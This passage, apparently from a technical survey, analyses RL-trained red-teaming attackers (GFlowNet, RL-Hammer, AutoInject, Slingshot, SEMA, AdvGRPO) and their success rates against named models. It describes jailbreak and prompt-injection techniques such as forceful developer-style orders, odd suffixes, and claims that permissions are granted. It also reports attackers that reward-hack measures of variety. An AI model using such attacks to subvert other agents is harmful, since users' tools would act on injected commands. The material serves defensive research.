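First, they compared attacks in pairs, which removes Z from the loss:

L(x₁, x₂) = (log [π(x₁) / π(x₂)] − log [R(x₁) / R(x₂)])²

In the homework example, characters earn 1.5 times as much reward as history, so the attacker should use them 1.5 times as often as history. At first it uses them only 0.4 times as often. Correcting this ratio through training does not require the total reward, and the loss still reaches zero only when the attacker samples every attack in proportion to its reward.

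Second, they ignored pairs with similar rewards, since the difference might be noise. Their main setting excludes any pair in which the larger reward is less than about 1.65 times the smaller.

Third, they replaced the fluency term with a filter. The judge tends to give gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 or 0.3, so attackers trained without any fluency control learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks. Multiplying the reward by the probability the starting model gives the attack prevents this, but confines the attacker to what that model was already likely to write. The filter checks only the seven least likely tokens in an attack and withholds the reward if they are too improbable on average.

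Out of 1,024 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary GFlowNet found about 18 distinct successful ones and Stable-GFlowNet found 134, though their success rates were nearly the same (94% and 93%). Successful prompts with similar embeddings counted as one attack. Both methods took about the same time and memory to train.

Most of the gain comes from changes other than the pairwise loss, which the name and the theory emphasise. In tests that added one change at a time, an attacker trained with the ordinary loss found 14 distinct attacks with the old fluency term and 67 with the filter. The pairwise loss raised this to 108, and ignoring similar pairs raised it to 121. Replacing Z with an average over the batch, as Bartoldson's team had done, gave 106. The averaged loss and the pairwise loss are the same up to a constant factor when every pair in a batch counts, so the difference between their success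 rates in these tests, 91% and 83%, probably comes from chance variation between runs. The pairwise form is useful mainly because it allows the attacker to skip noisy pairs.

In cross-tests, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks got past a defender trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while 0.03% of ordinary GFlowNet attacks got past a defender trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. On four models it had not trained against, Stable-GFlowNet found between 35 and 90 distinct attacks.

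### The same method in Turkish

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, used Lee's two stages to train attackers in English and Turkish against Gemma 3 4B. In one comparison, an attacker that had only imitated example attacks succeeded 8% of the time. After the GFlowNet search and retraining, it succeeded 79% of the time, and the average similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

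The Turkish attacker succeeded more often than the English one, but its attacks were less varied. When Ozcam and colleagues tried both on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the English attacks kept their high success rate, while the Turkish ones lost much of theirs. They attribute the drop to the lack of variety in the Turkish attacks. That fits the single-prompt attacker's failure to transfer in Lee's experiments, but the larger model may also be better at refusing requests in Turkish.

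Training with Llama Guard as the judge instead of Qwen3Guard made the attacks more successful but less varied in Turkish, and less successful but more varied in English.

### How varied the attacks are

Lee's team measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, tested how much such distances depend on the request and on the attack technique, using prompts written for 50 harmful requests with various named techniques. With one embedding model, two prompts that shared both the request and the technique had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the technique lowered this to 0.65, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.35. Across two embedding models and two lists of techniques, changing the request always had at least twice as much effect as changing the technique.

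This is a particular problem for GFlowNet attackers because they choose their own requests. An attacker that asked the homework helper for swear words, exam answers and gossip about teachers would look varied, even if its only technique was to ask bluntly. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) adds that prompts can have distant embeddings without covering different kinds of harm. Yun and colleagues found that their GFlowNet attacker's prompts were far apart by this measure but nearly all about privacy.

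They therefore proposed another measure, the share of pairs of attacks that the judge assigns to different harm categories. By this measure, Active Attacks was clearly more varied than the other methods, and its printed prompts against Qwen2.5-1.5B cover six of the judge's eleven categories. The measure ignores differences in wording, but it also ignores differences in technique.

Kwon's count of distinct attacks also relies on embeddings, and it favours attackers that succeed often. The table includes Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that other researchers trained to work against many models. A lower self-BLEU means more varied wording.

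| Attacker | Success | Distinct successful attacks | Average distance | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

Nearly every successful attack from Jailbreak-R1 was distinct, while Stable-GFlowNet had about seven successes for each distinct attack. Stable-GFlowNet still found the most distinct attacks because it had so many more successes. A tester with a fixed number of attempts might reasonably prefer it, although its typical attack is less original.

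The printed examples suggest that much of the variety is in subject matter. All six of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts ask for a funny or catchy slogan, name or title for a disreputable business, such as a fraudulent website or a drugs shop. The team selected these prompts, so they may not be typical, but an embedding-based count could easily treat several as distinct.

The cross-tests between attackers and defenders avoid these problems because they don't need a definition of variety. If a defender trained on one set of attacks fails against another, the second set contains something the defender didn't learn from the first. The tests don't show whether that is a new subject, technique or phrasing.

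### What the attacker can reach and the judge can recognise

The proof that a GFlowNet samples in proportion to reward assumes that the loss is zero for every possible attack. In practice, training uses only attacks that the attacker has written, and a technique that the starting model almost never uses may never appear. Lee's attacker started from blunt toxic requests, and its published attacks are still mostly of that kind, beginning with words like "Research", "Outline" or "Compose". Ozcam's team added 600 of their own manipulative prompts to the starting examples, presumably to widen this range.

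Active Attacks has the same limit. It resets the attacker to the same starting model, so each new round explores what that model can already write. Old successes no longer earn reward, which encourages the attacker to try less likely ideas but doesn't give it new ones.

The judge also limits which attacks the attacker learns, since an attack that causes harm the judge doesn't detect gets almost no reward. The judge can also reward attacks that fail. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with an older hate-speech classifier, it learned to ask for violence against apparently made-up groups such as "the Mizs". Llama 2 refused, but the classifier rated the exchange 96% likely to be toxic. Llama Guard, a newer judge, rated it 2%, so the team used Llama Guard for all the safety-trained targets.

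Newer judges make mistakes too. One of the six categories that Active Attacks reached was "specialized advice". The printed example asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, and the target correctly recommended an antitoxin. The judge counted this answer as a successful attack, which added a category to the attacker's variety score and would have put the question among those the target learns to refuse. Yun and colleagues found that safety training had little effect on six tests of general ability, but none of those tests measures whether the model has started refusing harmless questions.

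## RL-Hammer: strong prompt injections and gamed measures of variety

A GFlowNet attacker divides its attempts among the attacks that work. RL-Hammer, from the University of Maryland and Meta, is trained only to succeed, and its targets include models that had been hard to attack because their developers trained them to ignore injected instructions. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) describe in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* how they trained it and what happened when they tried to make its attacks more varied.

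The attacker is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that learns to rewrite a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, as a prompt injection. The injection goes into the output of a software tool, which the target reads while doing another task for its user. An attack succeeds if the target takes the intended action with the right details. A simple program can check this, so the attacker has no language-model judge to fool, unlike OpenAI's 2024 attacker.

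### Scoring attacks against each other

Wen and colleagues trained the attacker with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a language model to solve maths problems. The policy gradient needs a baseline to tell whether a reward is better than expected. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate the baseline, and this model is usually about as large as the first. GRPO instead has the attacker write a group of attacks on the same goal and uses their average reward. If the rewards are r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of attack i is

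Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. As before, attacks with a positive advantage become more likely.

Wen's team used groups of eight attacks. Suppose two of the eight unlock the door and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attack works, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect on training.

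If all eight attacks fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard implementations treat as an advantage of zero. The attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group has mixed results is

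1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate | Groups with mixed results | Attacks written per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 7.7% | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

This is the problem of sparse reward. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, handles it by generating extra groups and discarding those where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. This keeps each training batch full of useful groups, but generating the discarded ones still takes compute, and if the attacker never succeeds, every group is discarded.

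The formula also overestimates how many groups are useful, because some goals are harder than others. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* recorded the actual share in an experiment with groups of 16. Early in training, when about 4% of attacks succeeded, the formula predicts mixed results in half the groups, but only 39% had them. By the end, about 40% of attacks succeeded and the formula predicts nearly 100%, but the actual share was 89%. Attacks on some goals evidently still always succeeded or always failed.

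### Getting a signal from a resistant target

Plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B, which has no special defence against injections. Against commercial models and models with such defences, the success rate stayed near zero even after long training. Training on Llama first and then switching to GPT-4o didn't help, because by then the attacker had specialised in attacks that only worked on Llama, so it still received almost no reward.

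Partway through training on the easy target, however, the attacker occasionally wrote an attack that also worked on a resistant one. Wen and colleagues therefore trained it on both targets at once and rewarded each attack by the share of targets it worked on. With equal weights, an attack earns 1 if it works on both targets, 0.5 if it works on one, and 0 if it works on neither.

The attacker can learn from its successes against the easy target while all its attacks on the resistant one still fail. An attack that works on both gets the largest advantage. For example, if one attack in a group of eight works on both targets, three work only on the easy one and four fail on both, their advantages are +1.98, +0.54 and −0.90. Wen's team found that with an all-or-nothing reward, the attacker learned more slowly and produced much weaker attacks.

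They also removed the KL penalty, which discourages the attacker from moving away from its original model. The reward came close to the maximum without the penalty, but was noticeably lower with even the smallest one they tested. Removing it also reduced computation, because they no longer had to run the original model for comparison during training.

Removing the penalty probably made the attacks less varied, since nothing then kept the less successful techniques in use. Wen and colleagues didn't measure how varied the attacks were with the penalty in place, so their experiments can't show how much variety was lost.

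The last change required the attacker to put its injection between two markers. Without this rule, some attacks became extremely long and repetitive. The team also tried giving a small separate reward for using the markers correctly, but the attacker learned to use them and neglected the attack.

### Results on the models of 2025

The main experiment used InjecAgent, a collection of injection scenarios for AI agents, split into 310 cases for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Each attacker wrote eight attacks per case on each of 40 passes through the training set, or about 99,000 attacks in total. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries are expensive and might lead a provider to ban the account.

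The table compares RL-Hammer with the plain injected instruction and with GCG, the gradient search. Each RL-Hammer attacker trained on the target shown as well as on Llama 3.1 8B, with two exceptions. The attacker for Meta-SecAlign-70B trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B, and the attacker for GPT-5 also trained on GPT-5-mini. The SecAlign models are Llama models that Meta trained to resist prompt injection.

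| Target | Plain instruction | GCG | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 32% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 21% | 98% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0% | 5% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | not tested | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | not tested | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | not tested | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | not tested | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | not tested | 77% |

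The comparison with GCG is fairest on the Llama and SecAlign models, where GCG could use the target's weights. On GPT-4o, GCG had to use attacks transferred from other models, while RL-Hammer had trained against GPT-4o directly.

The test cases were also less new than they look. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a defence paper that uses the same split, explains that the 510 cases combine 17 user tasks with 30 injected instructions and were split at random. Almost all of the 30 instructions must therefore appear in the training set. The results show that RL-Hammer can achieve familiar goals in new combinations with user tasks, which is easier than achieving new goals.

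InjecAgent also gives the target only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark, gives it every tool in a simulated workplace. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about twice as often as the best hand-written template. Even when the attacker's instructions were presented as the user's own request, GPT-4o carried them out only 63% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. Many of the failed attacks may therefore have involved tasks that the models couldn't do anyway.

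These figures are for models from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. Researchers still use the method as a test, however. In late 2026, *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* and *Heads of Security* (2026), another defence paper, both trained new RL-Hammer attackers against their own models.

Transfer between commercial models was uneven. In the next table, each row is an attacker and each column is a model that Wen and colleagues tested it on.

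| Trained on | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 0% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 63% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

No attacker succeeded more than 1% of the time on GPT-5 without training on it, including the one that reached 92% on GPT-5-mini. Two models from the same developer don't necessarily share a weakness, although the attacker trained on the small SecAlign model worked just as well on the large one. Attacks can also transfer mostly in one direction. The attacker trained on GPT-5 worked on GPT-4o 63% of the time, while the one trained on GPT-4o almost never worked on GPT-5. To find out how vulnerable a particular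 model is, a tester would have to train an attacker on that model.

### Readable attacks, one technique per run

RL-Hammer's attacks are ordinary, mostly grammatical English, although the attacker is not rewarded for fluency. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the attacker starting as a language model. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, caught 85% of GCG's attacks but none of RL-Hammer's. Of the three other detectors tested, only a language-model judge caught most of RL-Hammer's attacks, and it caught none once the team also rewarded the attacker for evading it.

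A developer can read the instructions in an RL-Hammer attack, but cannot see why the target model follows them. Wen and colleagues print a polite attack and a bossy one that both worked, but they did not remove or change parts of an attack to find out which parts mattered.

Each trained attacker tends to settle on a single technique and use it for every goal. One attacker left the goal unchanged and added the same kind of text before and after it. Wen and colleagues point out that someone could discard the attacker model and reuse that text as a template. Reinforcement learning was supposed to have an advantage over GCG because it produces a model that can write a new attack for each goal, but in this case about 99,000 attempts produced a readable equivalent of a universal suffix.

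The team may have encouraged this pattern by suggesting in its instructions that the attacker add text before and after the goal. The instructions also contain nothing about the user's task or the document that will carry the injection, so RL-Hammer, like OpenAI's 2024 attacker, can't adapt its injections to their surroundings.

Training again with a different random seed can lead to a different technique, so some of the rigidity belongs to the single run and not to the method. The target matters as well. *Heads of Security* prints attacks for the same goals from two RL-Hammer attackers. The attacker trained on a SecAlign model wrote long, repetitive injections, whereas the attacker trained on the paper's own defended model wrote shorter ones that claimed the necessary permissions were already in place. (The printed attacks on SecAlign succeeded and the others failed.)

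A tester could collect several techniques by training several attackers, but each would need a full training run. Wen and colleagues don't report how many different techniques their runs found, so it's hard to say how soon new runs would start repeating earlier techniques.

### Four measures of variety

Wen and colleagues also tried to get more variety from a single attacker by adding a reward for it. They tested four measures, each of which compares pairs of attacks:

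- **BLEU** counts the word sequences that two attacks share.
- **BERTScore** matches the words of one attack with words of similar meaning in the other.
- **Embedding similarity** compares the attacks' overall meanings.
- **A language-model judge**, GPT-4o-mini, answers whether two attacks rely on the same strategy.

Lower scores in the table mean more variety. The target was apparently Llama 3.1 8B, since the plain instructions succeeded at the same rate as they did on that model.

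| Variety reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | Judge | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |
| Plain instructions, no attacker | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |

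Every reward improved the measure it was based on, and attack success never fell below 97%. But when the team read the attacks, they found that the attacker had gamed the measures of variety.

The attacker rewarded for a low BLEU score kept its technique but changed the capitalisation and swapped some words. The attacker rewarded for different embeddings also kept its technique, and put a different irrelevant question in front of the same injection each time, such as why people in ancient civilisations wore socks to bed but not to the gym, or why a farmer wears his watch on the left hand when reversing a car.

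This is reward hacking, where training raises a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Suppose the attacker's best technique always works and its next best works 60% of the time. Switching techniques would lower the expected reward for success by 0.4, whereas adding a question about socks changes the embedding and barely lowers that reward. OpenAI's 2024 attacker had similarly learned to add arbitrary text, which is why Beutel and colleagues penalised length.

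The judge's scores are the most worrying, because it was the only measure that assessed technique directly. It almost never classed two attacks from the embedding-rewarded attacker as using the same strategy, although the printed pair is identical apart from the opening question. The plain instructions also got a perfect score for variety, even though they all simply ask for what the attacker wants. They must have come from different goals, since two copies of the same instruction would be identical, so the judge seems to have counted different requests as different strategies.

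Wen and colleagues print examples only for the BLEU and embedding rewards and don't say how many attacks they read, so the evidence that the attacker gamed the other two rewards is weaker. But the scores show that the measures disagree. The BLEU reward almost eliminated shared word sequences while making the embeddings more similar, and the judge reward produced attacks that scored well with the judge without changing how similar the embeddings were.

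### Rewarding rare techniques

One response is to reward the attacker for using rare techniques, as Song and colleagues' CoFiBreak does for jailbreaks spread over several messages. A language model labels the techniques in each message, and an attack earns a higher reward if those techniques are rare in its GRPO group. A second reward is based on comparing the attacks' embeddings after removing the part that represents the goal.

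Only attacks that already work fairly well can earn either reward. In a test on 30 goals, removing this condition raised the measured variety from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut success on the first attempt from 67% to 41%.

Song's team checked the results with a separate list of 397 techniques not used in training. They compared CoFiBreak with SEMA, an attacker trained only for success, on GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the same number of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used between 1.6 and 2 times as many techniques as SEMA. Although CoFiBreak had trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, on one set of requests it succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 28% of first attempts, and on 71% of requests within ten attempts.

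Variety was also useful because the models had different weaknesses. Fictional settings worked best on GPT-5-mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to requests for step-by-step instructions. An attacker limited to one of these techniques would have understated one model's vulnerability.

Language models assigned the labels in both training and testing, so labels as unreliable as those of Wen's judge would distort the results. Using a different list for the test makes it less likely that the attacker merely learned to exploit the labeller, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that both labellers share.

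### AutoInject: learning from failures

RL-Hammer deals with sparse reward by adding an easier target, while *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) ranks failed attempts. Its attacker, AutoInject, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens for a fixed, hand-written injection. Another language model compares each new suffix with the best one so far and gives the probability that the new one is more likely to work. This probability becomes part of the reward.

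Eight failures now usually earn eight different rewards, so GRPO can learn from them. However, the differences come only from the comparison model, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Chen and colleagues reduce the weight of the comparison as training goes on, so actual success counts for more.

They tested each component on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

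| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

An untrained model that made many attempts did nearly as well as the full method on the easier target. On the harder target, training and comparison together doubled the success rate, but either one alone had little effect.

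AutoInject starts a new search for each combination of user task and injected goal, using up to 260 queries. On the full benchmark, its reported success rate was 58% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the best hand-written template reached 24%, and 11% against GPT-5-nano, where the template reached 2%. Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts, since a template doesn't get 260 tries at each case.

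The same goes for the stranger result that GPT-5-nano completed 90% of its users' tasks under attack but only 80% without one. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to AutoInject's reward, which also favors suffixes that leave the user's task intact. But their measure counts a task as completed if any successful attack leaves it intact, which gives the model many chances to complete it.

In a fairer comparison, an evolutionary search had the same budget and helper models as AutoInject. The two methods performed about equally against two small open models, but against GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded on 37% of the banking tasks and the evolutionary search on 14%.

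Chen and colleagues also compared AutoInject with RL-Hammer by training both on GPT-5-nano and trying the attacks on eight cases from four kinds of workplace. AutoInject did significantly better on four of the five targets. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoInject succeeded 56% of the time and RL-Hammer never did. RL-Hammer did better on the fifth target, GPT-5-nano, but succeeded only on the two banking cases, which resembled its training tasks.

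That looks like rigidity, but RL-Hammer had a budget of only 3,900 queries in this test, a small fraction of what Wen's team used. AutoInject's suffixes also came from the five source cases where it had been most successful. The test had only eight cases, so the result is at most suggestive.

AutoInject also kept returning to one kind of attack, a family of nonsensical suffixes built around a misspelt "hallelujah". The best of them worked on 70 of 949 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53 for GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues suggest that religious or formal language may be associated with compliance in the models' training data. They also mention that the attacker may have picked up the pattern from examples in its own prompt. Either way, starting from a language model doesn't guarantee readable attacks, even with a KL penalty, which AutoInject kept. The penalty wouldn't discourage nonsense that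 the starting model would also write after seeing the same examples.

### Slingshot: commands instead of persuasion

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) train Slingshot, an attacker model with 7 billion parameters, to talk to a larger AI agent and get it to do something it would normally refuse. The agent has access to tools such as email and banking, and as with RL-Hammer, a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. They train Slingshot with a method related to GRPO against two versions of the agent, one of which is told to be especially careful about security. While successes are rare, a judge also gives partial credit for a coherent strategy.

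Slingshot had a 67% success rate on 41 difficult test tasks against Qwen2.5-32B, the agent it trained against, compared with 1.7% for the untrained attacker. Training took 156 hours of computing on one type of high-end chip.

The attacker learned to give short, forceful orders that resemble the instructions developers write for their own systems, not the elaborate social engineering Nellessen and Kachman expected. Different training runs produced variations on this approach, including one that added a string of upbeat business phrases. A version limited to one message peaked at 73% during training, and a version allowed three peaked at 77%. The single-message attacks were about 70 tokens long, though the attacker had room for many more.

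This doesn't rule out that persuasion could work. Slingshot was a small model, it could send at most three messages, and its reward provided no incentive to find a subtler approach once orders were working.

Slingshot's results also fit the pattern expected of an attacker with one technique. Its chance of succeeding within ten attempts averaged 80%, but it would have been nearly 100% if every task had a 67% chance of success on each attempt. Slingshot must have succeeded easily on most tasks and almost never on some of the others, where repeating the same kind of order didn't help.

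The technique worked well on some models that Slingshot had never trained on, including DeepSeek V3.1 (58%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (56%). But on Gemini, an untrained attacker with a non-adversarial prompt already succeeded 41% of the time. On GPT-5 Nano, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick, Slingshot succeeded at most 1% of the time, less often than the untrained attacker. GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of Slingshot's attempts, compared with 62% of the untrained attacker's.

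## AdvGRPO: attacks over whole conversations and the loss of variety during training

Slingshot did only slightly better with three messages than with one, but it had settled on giving orders, which don't need a conversation. Other attackers use their early messages to prepare for the last one. A pupil might ask the homework helper about life on a pirate ship, then about injuries at sea, and finally what the captain shouted when a cannon rolled over his foot. None of these questions mentions swearing, and the last one works only because of the earlier ones.

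### Planning every message in advance

Each extra message multiplies the number of conversations an attacker could have. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the search by making the attacker write all its messages before the conversation starts. These messages don't depend on the target's replies, so the attacker searches only over its own messages.

AdvGRPO was also designed to prevent intent drift, where a conversation wanders from the original goal to something harmless. In one test, an earlier attacker called ActorAttack was supposed to get a tutorial on identity theft, but it ended by asking how a famous con man's techniques had influenced modern security. ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 88.3% under a judge that only checked for refusals and 6.5% under a stricter one.

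SEMA's attacker first learns from its own correctly formatted plans, because safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks and weaker models often get the format wrong. GRPO, the method behind RL-Hammer, then trains it with the reward

R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

plus a point for correct formatting. A judge reads the target's final reply and scores from 0 to 1 how well it answers the original request, how risky it is and how detailed it is. A reply to some other question therefore earns almost nothing, however risky or detailed it may be. Without the alignment score, average success fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. When Feng's team rewarded the attacker simply for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The targets never refused, and the attacks never succeeded.

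With the full reward, SEMA succeeded on its first attempt at 75.0% of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, averaged over three targets. The best of the other methods reached 55.1%. Some of those methods adapt to replies, but most of them had adapted to GPT-4.1-mini's replies, and the team then replayed the same messages to the other targets, which is hardly a fair test of adapting. On GPT-4.1-mini itself, SEMA still succeeded 79.8% of the time, compared with 47.8% for Crescendo, which builds each message on the last reply but has no training.

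Allowing more messages during training helped up to a limit of seven, but a limit of ten did worse. Feng and colleagues suspect that their attacker, with 3 billion parameters, was too small to write good ten-message plans.

As with RL-Hammer, different training runs settled on different approaches. One published plan moves from general questions to a specific one, and in another the attacker claims to be doing research for a thriller. A single attacker may still repeat itself. When Song and colleagues compared seven attackers that use several messages, SEMA's attacks were the least varied.

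### Choosing a strategy separately from the wording

*There are Levels to It* divides the attacker into two policies. Before each message, a high-level policy uses the goal and the conversation so far to choose a guide, such as a persona to adopt. A low-level policy, which is not given the goal, then writes the message.

If R is a safety classifier's probability that a text is unsafe, a is the attacker's message and v is the target's reply, the high-level policy earns

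R(v) − R(a)

for each turn. The best result is a harmful reply to a harmless-looking message. Training also counts the rewards expected from later turns, so a guide that achieves nothing now can still be worth choosing if it prepares for something later.

The low-level policy receives a similar reward, with an extra term for following the guide, and training divides this reward among the tokens of the message. The training procedure hides a token, scores the exchange again and credits the token with the difference. It also hides tokens in pairs, because a sentence about mutinying against a pirate and stealing his ship stays hostile if only one of the verbs is hidden. The target doesn't answer the altered message, so the credit reflects the token's effect on the classifier's score, and a token can receive credit without having caused the reply.

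Against Llama 3.1 8B, the full system succeeded on 75.2% of HarmBench requests within five turns, while an attacker with only the low-level policy succeeded on 31.2%. Training just one of the system's two policies gave a success rate of 40.7% for the high-level policy and 47.0% for the low-level one.

These figures come from tests in which the target saw only the latest message. When the target saw the whole conversation, success fell to 62.5% on Llama but rose from 35.0% to 41.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. None of the other methods exceeded 20% on GPT-5.4-mini in that setting.

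The attacks were also more varied, although the reward had no term for variety. The average distance between them was 0.92 when the high-level policy wrote its own guides, 0.85 when it chose from ten templates and 0.55 without a high-level policy. These distances partly reflect differences between requests, but all three versions used the same requests, so the guides probably explain some of the gap.

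### Adapting to each reply

Microsoft's AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*) uses a single policy again, but the policy reads each reply before writing the next message. Each message is a separate training example with its own reward. If the homework helper refuses the second message and swears after the third, training discourages the second and encourages the third. The conversation ends early if a reply scores above 0.9 out of 1.

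Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) had already objected to this kind of reward in *TROJail*, because an early message may draw a harmless reply and still be essential to the attack. The question about life on a pirate ship would earn nothing, although the final question depends on it. Their attacker also reads replies, but its main reward depends on the last one, and training applies that reward to every message in the conversation.

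A single reward at the end gives little guidance about which messages helped. Xiong's team therefore added two smaller rewards for each turn. The first measures how harmful the reply is and is set to zero if the target refuses. The second measures how close the reply is in meaning to the original request, and counts for more in later turns. With these additions, average success rose from 81.43% to 86.23%. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) also rewards whole conversations, but explores several possible messages at each turn and prunes the less useful branches.

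Bullwinkel and colleagues compared AdvGRPO with SEMA, using attackers built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The table shows success on HarmBench.

| Target | AdvGRPO, one message | AdvGRPO, up to five messages | SEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (AdvGRPO's training target) | 79.5% | 91.0% | 84.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 67.5% | 82.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.5% | 86.0% | 75.5% |

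Bullwinkel's team suggests that AdvGRPO generalises better because it can adapt, while SEMA may overfit to plans that worked on its training requests. The table is consistent with this, but the attackers differed in other ways. AdvGRPO trained against GPT-4.1 and SEMA against small Llama models, and the team found that stronger training targets produce attacks that transfer better. AdvGRPO may also have had more chances to succeed, because any of its five messages could count if the tests ended conversations early, as training did, whereas SEMA's judges read only the last reply.

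On AdvBench, another standard collection, SEMA did better on three of the four targets. That comparison favours SEMA because it had trained on 80% of AdvBench. The test used about a quarter of the collection, so some of the test requests must have been in SEMA's training set.

Song's results also suggest that an attacker doesn't need to adapt to the target's replies. CoFiBreak, the attacker they rewarded for using rare techniques, writes all its messages in advance, yet it succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 52.8% of HarmBench requests within ten attempts, compared with 40.9% for Crescendo and 15.1% for TROJail. CoFiBreak also took 0.05 seconds to write an attack, compared with 0.94 seconds for TROJail and 2.6 for Crescendo, which both have to wait for replies.

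None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the attacker reading the target's replies. Isolating it would require training the same attacker against the same target twice, once with the replies hidden.

### Separate rewards for the reply and the attack

AdvGRPO's main reward, A, scores the target's reply much as SEMA's does. A judge gives it marks out of ten for answering the request (a), for harmfulness (c) and for detail (d), and

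A = a(c + d) / 200

A reply with marks of 9, 6 and 8 scores 0.63. This reward doesn't cover the attacker's own message, so a second reward, P, scores how well that message stays on the goal, follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions and reads. P drops to zero if the attacker starts answering the harmful request itself, as it often did in longer conversations.

Attackers that reason before they write get a third reward, T, for brief reasoning that commits to the task. Before training, a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model almost never succeeded because it recognised what it was doing and held back. After training, it succeeded with a single message on 71.0% of HarmBench requests.

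Adding these rewards together can make the smaller differences almost irrelevant. Suppose four attacks score 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the reply and 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 for the message, and the message counts half as much. If training adds the scores and then normalises the total, as GRPO does, the advantages are −1.05, −0.95, +0.95 and +1.05. The better message raises an attack's advantage by only 0.1, while the higher reply score raises it by 2.

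AdvGRPO uses a method called GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding them. Each score then becomes −1 or +1, and after weighting and a final rescaling the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The successful attacks still get the higher advantages, but the quality of the message now clearly affects them too.

Removing a model's refusals alone did not make it a good attacker. In attacks over several messages, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to stop refusing succeeded on 55.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 60.0% for the ordinary version and 91.0% for the version trained with AdvGRPO.

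### Training the attacker and defender together

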